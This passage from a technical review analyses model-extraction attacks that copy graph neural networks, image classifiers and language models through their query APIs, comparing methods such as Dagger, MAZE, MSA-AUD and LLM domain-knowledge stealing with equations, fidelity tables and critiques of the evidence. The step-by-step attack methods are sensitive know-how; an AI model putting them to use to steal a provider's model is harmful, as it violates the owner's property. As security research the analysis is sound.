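where $D_j$ is the number of edges at node $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the direct neighbours. Suppose two queried neighbours have the features 0.6 and 0.9 and have two and three edges, and one queried node two steps away has the feature 0.8 and four edges. With $\alpha=0.8$ the estimate is $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.2=0.28$. This is lower than any of the three known values, because each value is first divided by the node's number of edges. The surrogate, also a GNN, then trains on the whole patchwork of real and estimated features, but only the queried nodes carry labels.

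Estimating the features of direct neighbours raised Attack-0's fidelity by only one to three points. Without these estimates, the attack still reached 86.9% on Cora, 81.6% on Citeseer and 87.9% on Pubmed. Also estimating features for nodes two steps away gave slightly lower fidelity than using direct neighbours alone. Most of Attack-0's advantage over the baseline therefore comes from using a graph model with the real edges between queried nodes.

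Attack-1 offers the fairest comparison with the baseline, because both attackers know only features. It uses Learning Discrete Structures, which looks for edges that help a GNN classify the nodes correctly. The learned edges need not be the real ones, but they raised fidelity over the baseline by 23.5 points on Cora, 12.2 on Citeseer and 9.6 on Pubmed.

In Attack-2 the attacker knows every edge but no features, and gives each node a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the node's own position and 0 everywhere else. The first layer of the surrogate then has one row of weights per node, so it learns a separate vector for each node from the target model's answers and the edges. Message passing carries information from queried nodes to the others. The surrogate can only classify nodes in this graph, since a new node has no row. Whether edges or features matter more depends on the graph. Compared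 with the baseline, which uses features but no edges, the surrogate's fidelity was lower on Citeseer and Pubmed but almost 22 points higher on Cora.

For the other four attacks, Wu and colleagues split each network into communities, trained a different victim on one part and gave the attacker another as the shadow graph. The fidelity scores of these attacks are therefore not directly comparable with those of the first three. Attack-4 and Attack-5 train on the shadow graph together with a graph of queried nodes, with no edges between the two. Attack-6 can't merge its data this way because one-hot vectors and real features have different lengths, so it trains two surrogates and a small network that combines their outputs into a final answer.

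Attack-3 does not query the victim. Its labels appear to come with the shadow graph, which would make the surrogate a second model trained on similar data. The surrogate's accuracy was within one point of the victim's on all three graphs, yet the two models agreed on only 71 to 82% of test nodes. This is roughly the fidelity that separate training produces without copying. Attack-4 adds the victim's answers for about 10% of the nodes, and fidelity rose by 0, 2.2 and 1.9 points. In these experiments, the victim's answers helped very little when the attacker already had a good shadow graph with labels.

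The query budgets were also large compared with the owner's labelled data. The victim model on Pubmed learned from 60 labelled nodes, while an attacker who queries 25% of the graph collects about 4,900 answers. On Cora, the corresponding numbers are 140 and about 680. Answers from an API may be much cheaper than labels from an expert, but these results are little evidence of how well an attack works with only a few queries.

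### The dispute over full-graph access

The three attacks that use no shadow graph all query nodes in the victim's training graph, a setting that Shen and colleagues call unrealistic. In their own attacks, the victim model uses only the edges in the graph that the attacker submits.

Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) claim in *Dagger* that, with a few exceptions for inductive models, the published code for GNN extraction runs the victim on the full graph and returns only the answers for the queried nodes. Those answers reflect neighbours that the attacker is not supposed to have. They criticise both Wu and colleagues' attacks and CEGA, the node-selection method from the previous section, for this practice and argue that it inflates the reported results.

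As with the transductive setting, how strong this objection is depends on who supplies the graph. It holds for a vendor whose customers upload their own graphs, because the model can only use the edges in the upload. It is weaker for a social network, which would run the model on its full graph anyway, but an attacker still can't assume they will see that graph when choosing queries or training the surrogate.

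Song and colleagues then test the stricter case. The attacker has 5% of the nodes and may submit only their induced subgraph, which is those nodes and the edges between them. The victim returns hard labels, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's backbone, the main body of the network below the final prediction layer.

An attacker who holds a random 5% of the nodes has few of the graph's edges. A node with $d$ neighbours keeps $0.05d$ of them on average, and the probability that it keeps none is about $0.95^d$. For a node with four neighbours, close to the average on Cora, that probability is about 81%. On Computer, a network of Amazon products that customers bought together, the average node has about 36 neighbours and keeps 1.8. In the example at the start of this section, the node with feature 0.2 would probably lose both its neighbours. The victim would then output "low" for that node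 instead of the "high" it outputs with the full graph, and the surrogate would learn the wrong output.

Song and colleagues measured how accurate the victim's labels are when it sees isolated nodes, induced subgraphs that reach one or two steps, and the full graph. Accuracy generally fell with fewer edges. On Cora and PubMed, however, the few available edges did not reliably help, and victims were sometimes less accurate on two-step subgraphs than on isolated nodes. Song and colleagues conclude that most neighbours in these subgraphs belong to other classes. This is hard to reconcile with their own data, in which nodes on Cora share a class with about 83% of their neighbours on average. Random selection should leave this proportion roughly unchanged. More likely, the subgraphs keep too few edges to make much difference, or a model trained on full neighbourhoods handles partial ones badly.

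The answers also became less evenly spread across classes. When the victim was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it returned the most frequent class up to 45 times as often as the rarest on Cora and 70 times as often on Computer. Another victim on Cora returned one of the seven classes only once and another never, so a surrogate trained on its answers couldn't learn the missing class.

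### How Dagger copes with fragments

Dagger is the attack that Song and colleagues designed for these conditions. Its surrogate first computes a vector $H^{(0)}$ for each node from that node's own features and only then spreads the vectors along the edges:

$$H^{(k)}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat A\,H^{(k-1)}+\alpha\,H^{(0)}.$$

Here $\hat A$ again records the edges, including one from each node to itself, and $\alpha$ is the share of the original vector that each step retains. A node with no neighbours receives only its own vector, so its vector in $H^{(k)}$ stays the same as in $H^{(0)}$. The surrogate can therefore use edges where they exist and still classify isolated nodes from their features.

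Dagger also uses the hard labels to create training examples for the surrogate that lie between classes, without new queries. It takes two queried nodes with different labels, mixes their internal vectors in a random proportion, and mixes the labels in the same proportion. For example, a vector that is 30% "databases" and 70% "theory" gets a label of 0.3 for "databases" and 0.7 for "theory". In a second phase, the attack freezes everything except the final layer and retrains that layer, sampling rare classes as often as common ones. It also adjusts the logits for the frequency of each class.

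Song and colleagues compared Dagger with Attack-0 and CEGA on four graphs and four victim backbones. One of the graphs, Physics, links authors who have written papers together. The table gives the lowest and highest fidelity across the backbones, in per cent, and the number of queries.

| Graph | Dagger | Queries | Attack-0 | Queries | CEGA | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.7–76.3 | 135 | 56.8–67.3 | 686 | 28.4–45.3 | 133 |
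| Computer | 72.8–88.6 | 687 | 54.7–82.7 | 8,401 | 50.9–76.8 | 690 |
| PubMed | 91.7–93.7 | 985 | 89.5–94.3 | 3,810 | 54.4–85.0 | 984 |
| Physics | 95.0–97.6 | 1,724 | 89.9–98.0 | 16,072 | 71.6–93.7 | 1,720 |

Dagger did better than Attack-0 in 12 of the 16 combinations of graph and victim, and always used far fewer queries. Attack-0 was slightly ahead in the other four, two on PubMed and two on Physics. The abstract reports 18 points more fidelity with a twelfth of the queries, but that result is for one victim on Computer. The extra training steps also matter mostly on the harder graphs. Without the blended examples, Dagger's fidelity to the graph attention network on Cora fell from 76.3% to 57.4%, while on PubMed the simplified versions did about as well as the full attack.

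Attack-0's fidelity to a graph convolutional network on Cora was 64.3% here, compared with 89.6% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The missing edges can't explain the whole difference, because the attacker also had 5% of the nodes instead of 25%, and the victim was trained on most of the graph instead of 140 labels. Still, Dagger's results show that extraction doesn't require access to the full graph. On PubMed and Physics, an attacker with fragments of the graph and hard labels reached more than 90% fidelity to every victim.

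Dagger's attacker still submits only nodes from the victim's training graph, a privilege to which Shen and colleagues object. The victim may well be less accurate on a competitor's own graph.

### Budgets and missing inputs in a larger benchmark

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, running twelve attacks on ten graphs with three random seeds each. Six of the attacks are Attack-0 to Attack-5. The others include CEGA, AdvMEA (which constructs its own query graphs) and three data-free attacks, DFEA I to III. The query budget ranged from 0.05 to 1.00 times the size of the test set.

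Extra queries soon brought little improvement. On Cora, the accuracy of Attack-0's surrogate rose from 67.4% at the smallest budget to 79.7% at 0.25, but reached only 81.7% at the full budget. Zhao and colleagues place the plateau for Wu and colleagues' attacks at about half the test-set size in one passage and a quarter in another. At medium budgets, the best attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. Under Song and colleagues' stricter rules, Dagger also gained little from querying more than 10% of the nodes, and 1% was enough for a good copy on PubMed and Physics.

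The benchmark also varied whether the attacker has features, edges, both or neither. The table shows fidelity in per cent, averaged over seven graphs and all five budgets.

| Attack | Both | Features only | Edges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 19.6 |
| Attack-1 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 19.0 |
| Attack-2 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| CEGA | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
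| DFEA I | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| DFEA III | 89.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that losing either features or edges hardly weakens strong attacks. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, whose attacker without features had 9 to 25 points less fidelity than the one with features and nearby edges. The row for Attack-2 is a possible reason to distrust the benchmark here. Attack-2 learns from edges alone, so it should fail when the attacker has none, but its fidelity stays at 75%. For at least some attacks, the benchmark's settings seem not to remove the information the attack uses. Song and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier code.

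The data-free attacks should give the same result in every column, since they never use real data. More surprisingly, two of them had the highest averages in the benchmark, above every attack with real nodes. The third, DFEA II, averaged about 73%, and its fidelity on Computers, the benchmark's name for the Amazon product network, fell from 43.9% to 28.4% as the budget grew. Song and colleagues report that the original DFEA II collapsed in their tests, and that even with real subgraphs in place of synthetic ones it reached only 30 to 52% fidelity on Cora. In *GraphIP-Bench* it had 97% fidelity on the same graph at the full budget. Because these results differ so much, neither is enough on its own to show whether synthetic graphs can replace real ones.

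Learning the edges was slow. Realistic, an attack that trains a separate model to predict edges, took 90 minutes on Cora and 976 minutes on the largest co-author network. Attack-0 took at most about two minutes on each of the seven graphs for which Zhao and colleagues list times. Realistic also had lower average fidelity in this benchmark, at 77% compared with 84% for Attack-0.

### Homophily and unlike architectures

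Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Edge homophily measures it as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 0.81 on Cora. Models trained on heterophilic graphs, where the tendency is weak, ought to be harder to copy. When neighbours resemble a node, averaging changes its features little, and an attacker can estimate missing neighbours from known ones. Both the node's own features and those estimates are misleading when the neighbours differ from it, as with the node whose feature value is 0.2 and whose neighbours have values of 0.9 and 0.8.

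Zhao and colleagues state that heterophilic graphs are systematically harder to steal, but they tested only two. On RomanEmpire, which is built from Wikipedia text and has a homophily of 0.29, the best attacks that use real data reached 77% fidelity at a budget of 0.25. On AmazonRatings, which has a homophily of 0.45, the best reached at least 93%, as high as on many homophilic graphs. They suggest that AmazonRatings is easier because its classes are ratings from 1 to 5, so neighbours in different classes can still be similar.

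The number of classes may matter as much as homophily. AmazonRatings has 5 classes and RomanEmpire has 18. OGBN-Arxiv, a large citation network with 40 classes, has a fairly high homophily of 0.70, yet the best attacks reached only about 75 to 82% on it. Two heterophilic graphs with such different results are not enough to separate the effects of homophily and class count.

AdvMEA is also weak evidence for an effect of homophily. It reached 21.9% fidelity on RomanEmpire, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its query generator's assumption that neighbours share a class. But it also reached only about 26% on OGBN-Arxiv and 22.8% on Computers at the full budget, and Computers has a homophily of 0.78. Since AdvMEA fails on homophilic graphs too, it probably has other problems. The Dagger results can't show whether homophily matters, because all four graphs are homophilic.

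The evidence on mismatched architectures is more consistent. According to Zhao and colleagues, a mismatch between the victim's and the surrogate's architecture reduces fidelity but does not prevent extraction. A mismatch could matter more when edges are scarce, because Song and colleagues found that two victim backbones agreed on only 51% of isolated nodes in the Computer dataset, compared with much higher agreement on the full graph. Still, Dagger used the same kind of surrogate against all four backbones and beat most attacks whose surrogates matched the victim. Changing the depth and width of its surrogate changed the results on Cora by only about 1 to 4%.

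### Copying a weak victim

Many of the victims in these experiments are not very accurate. Wu and colleagues' victims classified 70 to 82% of test nodes correctly. In *GraphIP-Bench*, the undefended victims on OGBN-Arxiv were 37.7 to 54.9% accurate, depending on the backbone. For the other graphs, the best guide to undefended accuracy is the victim's accuracy under a defence that returns only the top class, since this doesn't change any prediction. That accuracy was 42.7% on RomanEmpire, 41.6% on AmazonRatings and 34.8% on Computers.

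Zhao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on OGBN-Arxiv to the difficulty of telling 40 classes apart. That doesn't explain the low accuracy on Computers, which has ten classes. Song and colleagues reached 90.0% on Computers with a graph convolutional network of the same hidden size, though they used more training data. The benchmark's victim model for Computers was probably poorly trained, which could also explain why several attacks on it gave erratic results, with standard deviations across seeds of up to 45 points. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute CEGA's instability to the graph's many edges per node.

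High fidelity to a weak victim is of little use to an attacker who wants to steal an accurate model. If the victim on AmazonRatings is right on 41.6% of nodes and the surrogate agrees with it on 93%, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 34.6% and 48.6%. The same surrogate is more useful for reconnaissance. The victim errs on 58.4% of nodes and the models differ on at most 7%, so the surrogate repeats at least 88% of the victim's errors.

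When the victim is accurate, a surrogate can reach high fidelity without copying many of its errors. On Physics, one of Song and colleagues' victims was 96.3% accurate and its surrogate 95.5%. Two models this accurate must agree on at least 91.8% of nodes, even if they never err on the same node, so the measured fidelity of 97.2% is less remarkable than it looks.

A weak victim may also be easy to copy because it gives the same few answers most of the time. A surrogate that always predicts one class has a fidelity equal to that class's share of the victim's answers. One of Song and colleagues' own baselines, a surrogate trained on random synthetic graphs, reached 50.6% fidelity on Physics in this way, and its other scores are those of a model that assigns every node to the largest class. To rule this out, researchers need a score such as macro F1, which gives rare classes the same weight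 as common ones. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Attack-0's surrogates averaged 78% accuracy but only 65% macro F1, so they were noticeably worse on the rare classes, which are often the ones that matter in an application such as fraud detection.

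## Making queries when real data is scarce or absent

Most of the attacks described so far need hundreds or thousands of real inputs, but an attacker may have only a hundred suitable images, one small part of a graph, or no data at all. The attacker then has to create the remaining queries by altering any real examples or generating inputs from scratch.

### Altering a few real images

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation stretches a small set of real images into a larger one. Papernot and colleagues introduced it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The attacker sends a few seed images to the victim and trains a first surrogate on the answers. The next step uses the surrogate's gradient, a list of slopes that shows how its loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it takes no queries, because the attacker owns the surrogate. As Kariyappa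 and colleagues write the rule, an image $x$ with the victim's answer $r$ yields the new image

$$x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(r,f_S(x;\theta))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.5 if brightening it raises the loss, and 0.3 if darkening it does. The change makes the surrogate less likely to repeat the old answer. Whether the victim keeps that answer or switches to another, the result helps the attacker locate the boundary between two classes. The attacker adds the new image and the victim's answer to the training data, retrains the surrogate and repeats the procedure.

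Kariyappa and colleagues tested this attack with 100 seed images and six rounds. The surrogates reached 0.69 of the victim's accuracy on clothing, 0.27 on CIFAR-10, 0.18 on house numbers and 0.13 on traffic signs. Random noise worked far better on house numbers, reaching 0.82. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the attack's low accuracy to the altered images staying too similar to the seeds, and they found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds. A hundred seeds is also very few for the traffic sign dataset, which has 43 classes.

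### Altering graphs

*Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2020) gives the attacker one node of a citation network and everything within two edges of it. On Cora, these neighbourhoods averaged 46 nodes, or 1.7% of the graph. The attack creates many versions of the neighbourhood, each imitating one class. In each version, it draws a new set of words for every node, typical of papers in that class, and links all the nodes to one another. The victim classifies the rewritten nodes, and the surrogate trains on all the versions together. Unlike the image attack, it doesn't use the surrogate's gradient to decide what to change.

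The extra links reduce the influence of nodes that the attacker can't see. Suppose a node at the boundary has one neighbour inside the neighbourhood and three outside. If the victim averages over the node and its neighbours, the outside nodes supply three of the five values. Linking the node to all 45 others inside reduces their share to three of 49.

With ten versions per class (70 in total), fidelity on Cora averaged 77% over ten neighbourhoods, ranging from 64% for the smallest, which had 11 nodes, to 80%. One 13-node neighbourhood gave 36% fidelity with 7 versions, 81% with 70 and 82% with 700. On Pubmed, the best results were 82% and 83%. DeFazio and Ramesh were surprised that hard labels gave higher fidelity than soft labels.

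These results depend on generous assumptions. The attacker must know how often each word occurs in each class, which DeFazio and Ramesh calculated from the dataset. An attacker who sees only 1.7% of the graph would not have those figures. The attack also uses many answers, because the victim classifies every node in every version. Seventy versions of an average neighbourhood produce about 3,200 answers, more than the number of nodes in Cora. Wu and colleagues' Attack-0 reached 89.6% fidelity with about 680 answers, although it needed the features of as many real nodes. The rewriting would also be easy to notice. DeFazio and Ramesh estimate that on a social network where people have hundreds of friends, an attacker would need about 10,000 cooperating users to control a single neighbourhood.

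Altering real graphs to make queries is easier when the victim classifies whole graphs, because the attacker can change a copy without affecting anyone else's nodes. *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who holds 10% of the real graphs, or 1% for the largest dataset, and receives hard labels. The attacker tries to make the altered graphs look authentic and be as useful as possible for training the surrogate.

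The MSA-AU attack searches for graphs that leave the surrogate uncertain. It computes the slope of the surrogate's uncertainty for every entry of the adjacency matrix, the table that has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding an edge is a candidate change if raising its 0 would increase uncertainty, and removing an edge is a candidate if lowering its 1 would. The attack makes the most promising changes first, up to a limit of 5%, and stops early if a statistic such as the distribution of edges per node shifts too far. It leaves node features unchanged because altering them could produce contradictory records, such as a seven-year-old with twenty years of work experience.

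MSA-AU generates much the same graphs each round once the surrogate has nearly finished learning, because the surrogate's gradients hardly change between rounds. MSA-AD adds variety without using the surrogate. It takes two real graphs, selects a connected cluster containing a tenth of the nodes in each, and swaps the clusters along with their features. It uses PageRank to match central nodes with central ones, which keeps the results realistic. MSA-AUD swaps clusters first and then changes edges.

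The table shows fidelity in per cent when the victim and surrogate are both GraphSAGE networks. ENZYMES contains proteins, COIL-DEL contains graphs derived from pictures, NCI1 contains chemical compounds, and TRIANGLES contains artificial graphs whose class is the number of triangles in them.

| Training data for the surrogate | ENZYMES (6 classes) | COIL-DEL (100) | NCI1 (2) | TRIANGLES (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
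| Real graphs only | 43.5 | 22.8 | 84.3 | 34.7 |
| With Jacobian-based changes | 49.4 | 47.7 | 91.2 | 55.9 |
| With random graphs | 51.9 | 49.7 | 87.3 | 47.5 |
| MSA-AU | 57.7 | 59.0 | 94.4 | 60.9 |
| MSA-AD | 66.9 | 65.0 | 94.7 | 62.3 |
| MSA-AUD | 69.4 | 66.1 | 96.2 | 63.2 |

Zhu and colleagues applied Papernot and colleagues' method to graphs by treating the adjacency matrix as continuous, moving its entries along the gradient and rounding them back to 0 or 1. This did no better than random graphs on ENZYMES and COIL-DEL. Most of the improvement in the table comes from swapping clusters. The search for uncertain graphs (MSA-AU) adds only another 1 to 2.5 points, though it added up to ten with GIN, another graph architecture. The comparison slightly favours swapping because swapping also introduces new combinations of features, while MSA-AU can change only edges.

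All these results are for attackers who know the victim's architecture. On COIL-DEL, MSA-AUD's fidelity to a GraphSAGE victim fell from 66% to 29% when the surrogate was a graph convolutional network. When the victim was a graph convolutional network, a mismatched surrogate lowered fidelity by at most eight points. The 37-point drop is much larger than the effect of mismatched architectures that Zhao and colleagues describe for node classification.

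### Training a generator without any images

MAZE, the attack that Kariyappa and colleagues designed, needs no real images. It uses a second network, the generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The surrogate learns to match the victim on these images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two models disagree. MAZE measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

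$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the victim gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the surrogate 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. The surrogate's weights $\theta$ and the generator's weights $\phi$ pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_{z}\,D\big(f_V(G(z;\phi))\,\big\|\,f_S(G(z;\phi);\theta)\big).$$

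As the surrogate gets better at handling one kind of image, the generator gains more from producing another. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) also synthesises queries on which the victim and surrogate give different outputs.

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $L(x)$ changes with each pixel of an image $x$. Part of that slope depends on the victim's hidden weights, so MAZE estimates it from queries. It changes the image very slightly in a random direction, sends the changed version and compares the disagreement before and after. With $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, the estimate is

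$$\hat g(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{d\,\big(L(x+\varepsilon u_i)-L(x)\big)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $\varepsilon$, the size of the change, is 0.001. Take an image with two pixels and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the disagreement rises by 0.0002, the estimate is $2\times0.0002/0.001=0.4$ times the direction, or $(0.24, 0.32)$, so both pixels should become brighter. The attacker can then compute exactly how to adjust the generator's weights, because the generator is their own. Estimating slopes for the weights directly would take far more queries. A small colour image has 3,072 values, while the generator has on the order of millions of weights.

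MAZE uses 69% of its queries only for these estimates, which help train the generator. In each step, it generates 128 images for training the generator and makes 11 queries for each, one for the image itself and ten for its changed versions. It uses another five batches of 128 images to train the surrogate, for a total of $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries. MAZE also retrains the surrogate on stored answers from earlier steps, which requires no new queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

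With 30 million queries, MAZE's surrogates reached 0.99 of the victim's accuracy on house numbers, 0.97 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 on both clothing and traffic signs. To reach 0.95, MAZE needed about 5 million queries on house numbers and about 30 million on CIFAR-10. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 30 million queries would have cost 15,000 dollars. The Knockoff Nets attack reached 0.89 with 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, which would have cost 25 dollars at the same price.

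Better gradient estimates would not save MAZE many queries, even though ten random directions give only a rough estimate in 3,072 dimensions. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attack the victim's exact gradient, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average at smaller budgets and hardly at all at 30 million queries. Using fewer directions leaves more queries for training the surrogate. This helped on images of clothing and house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 using fewer than ten directions made the surrogate worse.

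A few real images reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. MAZE-PD, a version of MAZE for attackers with 100 images from the victim's training data, also trains the generator to produce images that resemble them. It reached between 0.97 and 1.0 of the victim's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries than MAZE. Jacobian-based augmentation had the same number of real images and never exceeded 0.69 of the victim's accuracy, but it also sent far fewer queries. If each round adds one altered version of every image collected so far, six rounds turn 100 images into only 6,400.

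### Edges have no small steps

MAZE's gradient estimator works only if the attacker can send an image that differs very slightly from the last one. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so the attacker can't make such a small change to it unless the service accepts weighted edges. The attacker could instead add or remove one edge at a time and record how the answers change, but a graph with as many nodes as Cora has about 3.7 million possible edges. Testing each of them once would produce a single gradient estimate and use a number of queries comparable to MAZE's total budget.

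Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing slopes on the surrogate. The surrogate's formula treats the adjacency matrix as a table of numbers, so the attacker can calculate its output even when an entry is 0.5. The victim receives only the finished graph, with every edge present or absent. Computing these slopes requires no queries to the victim, but they show where the surrogate is uncertain, not where it disagrees with the victim. MAZE trains its generator on that disagreement.

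A generator for graphs has the same difficulty. It could score each pair of nodes and draw an edge wherever the score exceeds a threshold. A tiny change to the scores would usually leave the edges unchanged, so the victim's answer would stay the same and the estimated slope would be zero. Occasionally a score would cross the threshold and the answer would jump. Dividing that jump by 0.001 would give a huge estimate that is little help in predicting the effect of other changes. Continuous node features don't have this problem, so an attacker can estimate slopes for them as MAZE does for pixels.

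Zhuang and colleagues nevertheless introduced a data-free attack on GNNs called StealGNN in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (2024). According to Song and colleagues, it trains a graph generator in competition with another network, sends the generated graphs to the victim and trains the surrogate on the answers. They criticise its heavy computation, unstable training and massive number of queries. They designed a competing attack, so they have an interest in criticising StealGNN, but unstable training would fit the contradictory results for data-free graph attacks in the previous section.

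An attacker with a small query budget can also do more of the work before querying. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who first obtains the victim's backbone without querying the victim directly, then uses a fixed number of queries on the most informative data. They report that the attack works on eight datasets, even with very few queries.

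### Letting language models write the prompts

A language model represents each token as a vector whose values can vary continuously. An attacker can compute slopes for these vectors on the surrogate, but the victim's API accepts only tokens. Testing replacements one by one is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 versions that differ in a single token. If the victim returns only text, the attacker also has no probabilities from which to calculate a slope. The random word sequences mentioned earlier, which *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) attributes to Krishna and colleagues, need no such search.

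*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack on text-generating models that builds new prompts from the victim's own answers. The attack starts with a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist terms. A program extracts the names of concepts from the answers and inserts each one into four question templates, for what it is, which types exist, what it does and what it is part of. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the last two questions would be about its effect on the body and the broader condition to which it belongs.

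The attack chooses among the waiting questions by the perplexity of the surrogate's answer. For an answer with $T$ tokens to which the surrogate gave the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

Perplexity falls from 4 when every token has a probability of 0.25 to about 1.1 when every token has a probability of 0.9. The attack sends the question with the highest perplexity to the victim and adds the answer to the surrogate's training data. If the two models' answers differ too much in meaning, the attack prompts the victim to explain the surrogate's mistake. If the victim's answer covers several topics, the attack generates a follow-up question for each. It also occasionally picks a question from the least covered group of topics. Like MAZE, the attack targets inputs that the surrogate handles badly, but it ranks finished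 questions instead of adjusting an input in small steps.

Li and colleagues used 500 queries and tested the surrogates on medical and financial questions. They compared their attack with Model Leeching, which sends a fixed list of questions, and EvoKD, which orders its questions by the surrogate's uncertainty. In these tests, both of these baselines used questions from public datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent with LLaMA-3.1 8B as the surrogate.

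| Test | Surrogate before the attack | EvoKD | Model Leeching | Li and colleagues' attack | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.0 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
| PubMedQA | 55.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| ChemProt | 24.7 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| FOMC | 41.0 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| HeadLine | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| FPB | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

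The new attack beat both others on five of the six tests. On the medical tests, though, much of the improvement came simply from training on 500 answers. On MedQA, the fixed list raised accuracy by 9.1 points, and the attack's own prompts raised it by 13.0. Li and colleagues also say that their attack beat the final results of both others on MedQA with only 30% of its queries. However, its accuracy at that stage was 59.5%, above Model Leeching's result but below the 60.5% in the table for EvoKD.

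They also claim that the attack can discover an unfamiliar field without help. Their results table lists GPT-4.1 as the victim, but their description of the experiments mentions victims trained for each field. A model trained for medicine would probably use medical terms when answering open-ended prompts. A general model would have no such leaning towards medicine over finance, so the attacker would have to choose the field.

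*MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) tested an adapted version of the attack with 500 question-answer pairs and newer surrogates from the Qwen3.5 family. Over three model sizes and six tests in medicine and cybersecurity, accuracy rose by up to 8.5 points but fell by 2.5 in one case. The paper also suggests that the surrogate's mistakes may be a poor guide to what to ask next. When 179 medical questions that a surrogate had answered wrongly were reworded, it answered 129 of them correctly, so many of the errors depended on the wording and didn't show a lack of knowledge.

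MapSteal builds new questions from the victim's responses, without consulting the surrogate. Besides an answer, the victim's responses also include further topics, which the attack turns into new questions. A question about appendicitis can lead to one about appendicitis in elderly patients, then one about elderly patients with cognitive impairment. The method had the highest average accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of surrogate and test. Extra queries brought diminishing returns. The medium-sized surrogate's accuracy on three medical tests averaged about 45.2% before training, 47.3% after training on 40 question-answer pairs, and 48.9% after training on 500.

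Li and colleagues' attack did less well in a broader test, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of six attacks. Its surrogate produced the text most similar to the victim's but came fourth in accuracy, at 59.1% compared with 61.1% for the best, and its accuracy fell as the budget grew from 100 to 10,000 queries. However, the benchmark tested general abilities, and the other attacks drew on a pool of real questions from five of the six collections used to measure accuracy. The result shows the advantage of having suitable questions more than any weakness in specialist fields. Yushun Dong is a co-author of all three papers, so none is an independent check on the others.

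### How many queries each kind of data needs

The table compares real queries with altered or generated ones. Each pair of rows uses the same dataset or test. The COIL-DEL numbers are upper limits, calculated from the dataset's size and 20 rounds of alteration.

| Victim's task | Queries | Answers from the victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Real images from CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.89 of victim's accuracy |
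| CIFAR-10 images | Generated by MAZE | 30 million | 0.97 of victim's accuracy |
| Nodes in Cora | Real nodes, Attack-0 | About 680 | 89.6% fidelity |
| Nodes in Cora | Rewritten neighbourhoods | About 3,200 | 77% fidelity |
| COIL-DEL graphs | Real graphs | Up to 390 | 22.8% fidelity |
| COIL-DEL graphs | Real and altered graphs, MSA-AUD | Up to 8,190 | 66.1% fidelity |
| MedQA questions | Existing questions, Model Leeching | 500 | 58.1% accuracy |
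| MedQA questions | Based on the victim's answers | 500 | 62.0% accuracy |

MAZE needed 600 times as many queries as the attack with borrowed images to recover eight more percentage points of the victim's accuracy. For text, generated prompts worked slightly better than existing questions with the same number of queries. The 60,000-fold difference in queries between MAZE and the text attack is not a fair measure of how much easier language models are to copy than image classifiers, because MAZE's surrogate began with random weights, whereas LLaMA could already answer 49% of the MedQA questions before the attack. The text attack also copied only some knowledge of one field, and its surrogate was still 13.5 points less accurate than the victim.

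The answers to queries also differ in size. MAZE receives ten probabilities for each CIFAR-10 image, while a language model may return several paragraphs, and the surrogate can learn from every token. In DeFazio and Ramesh's attack, one altered neighbourhood returns dozens of labels, so counting neighbourhoods instead of labels would reduce the reported number of queries by a factor of about 46.

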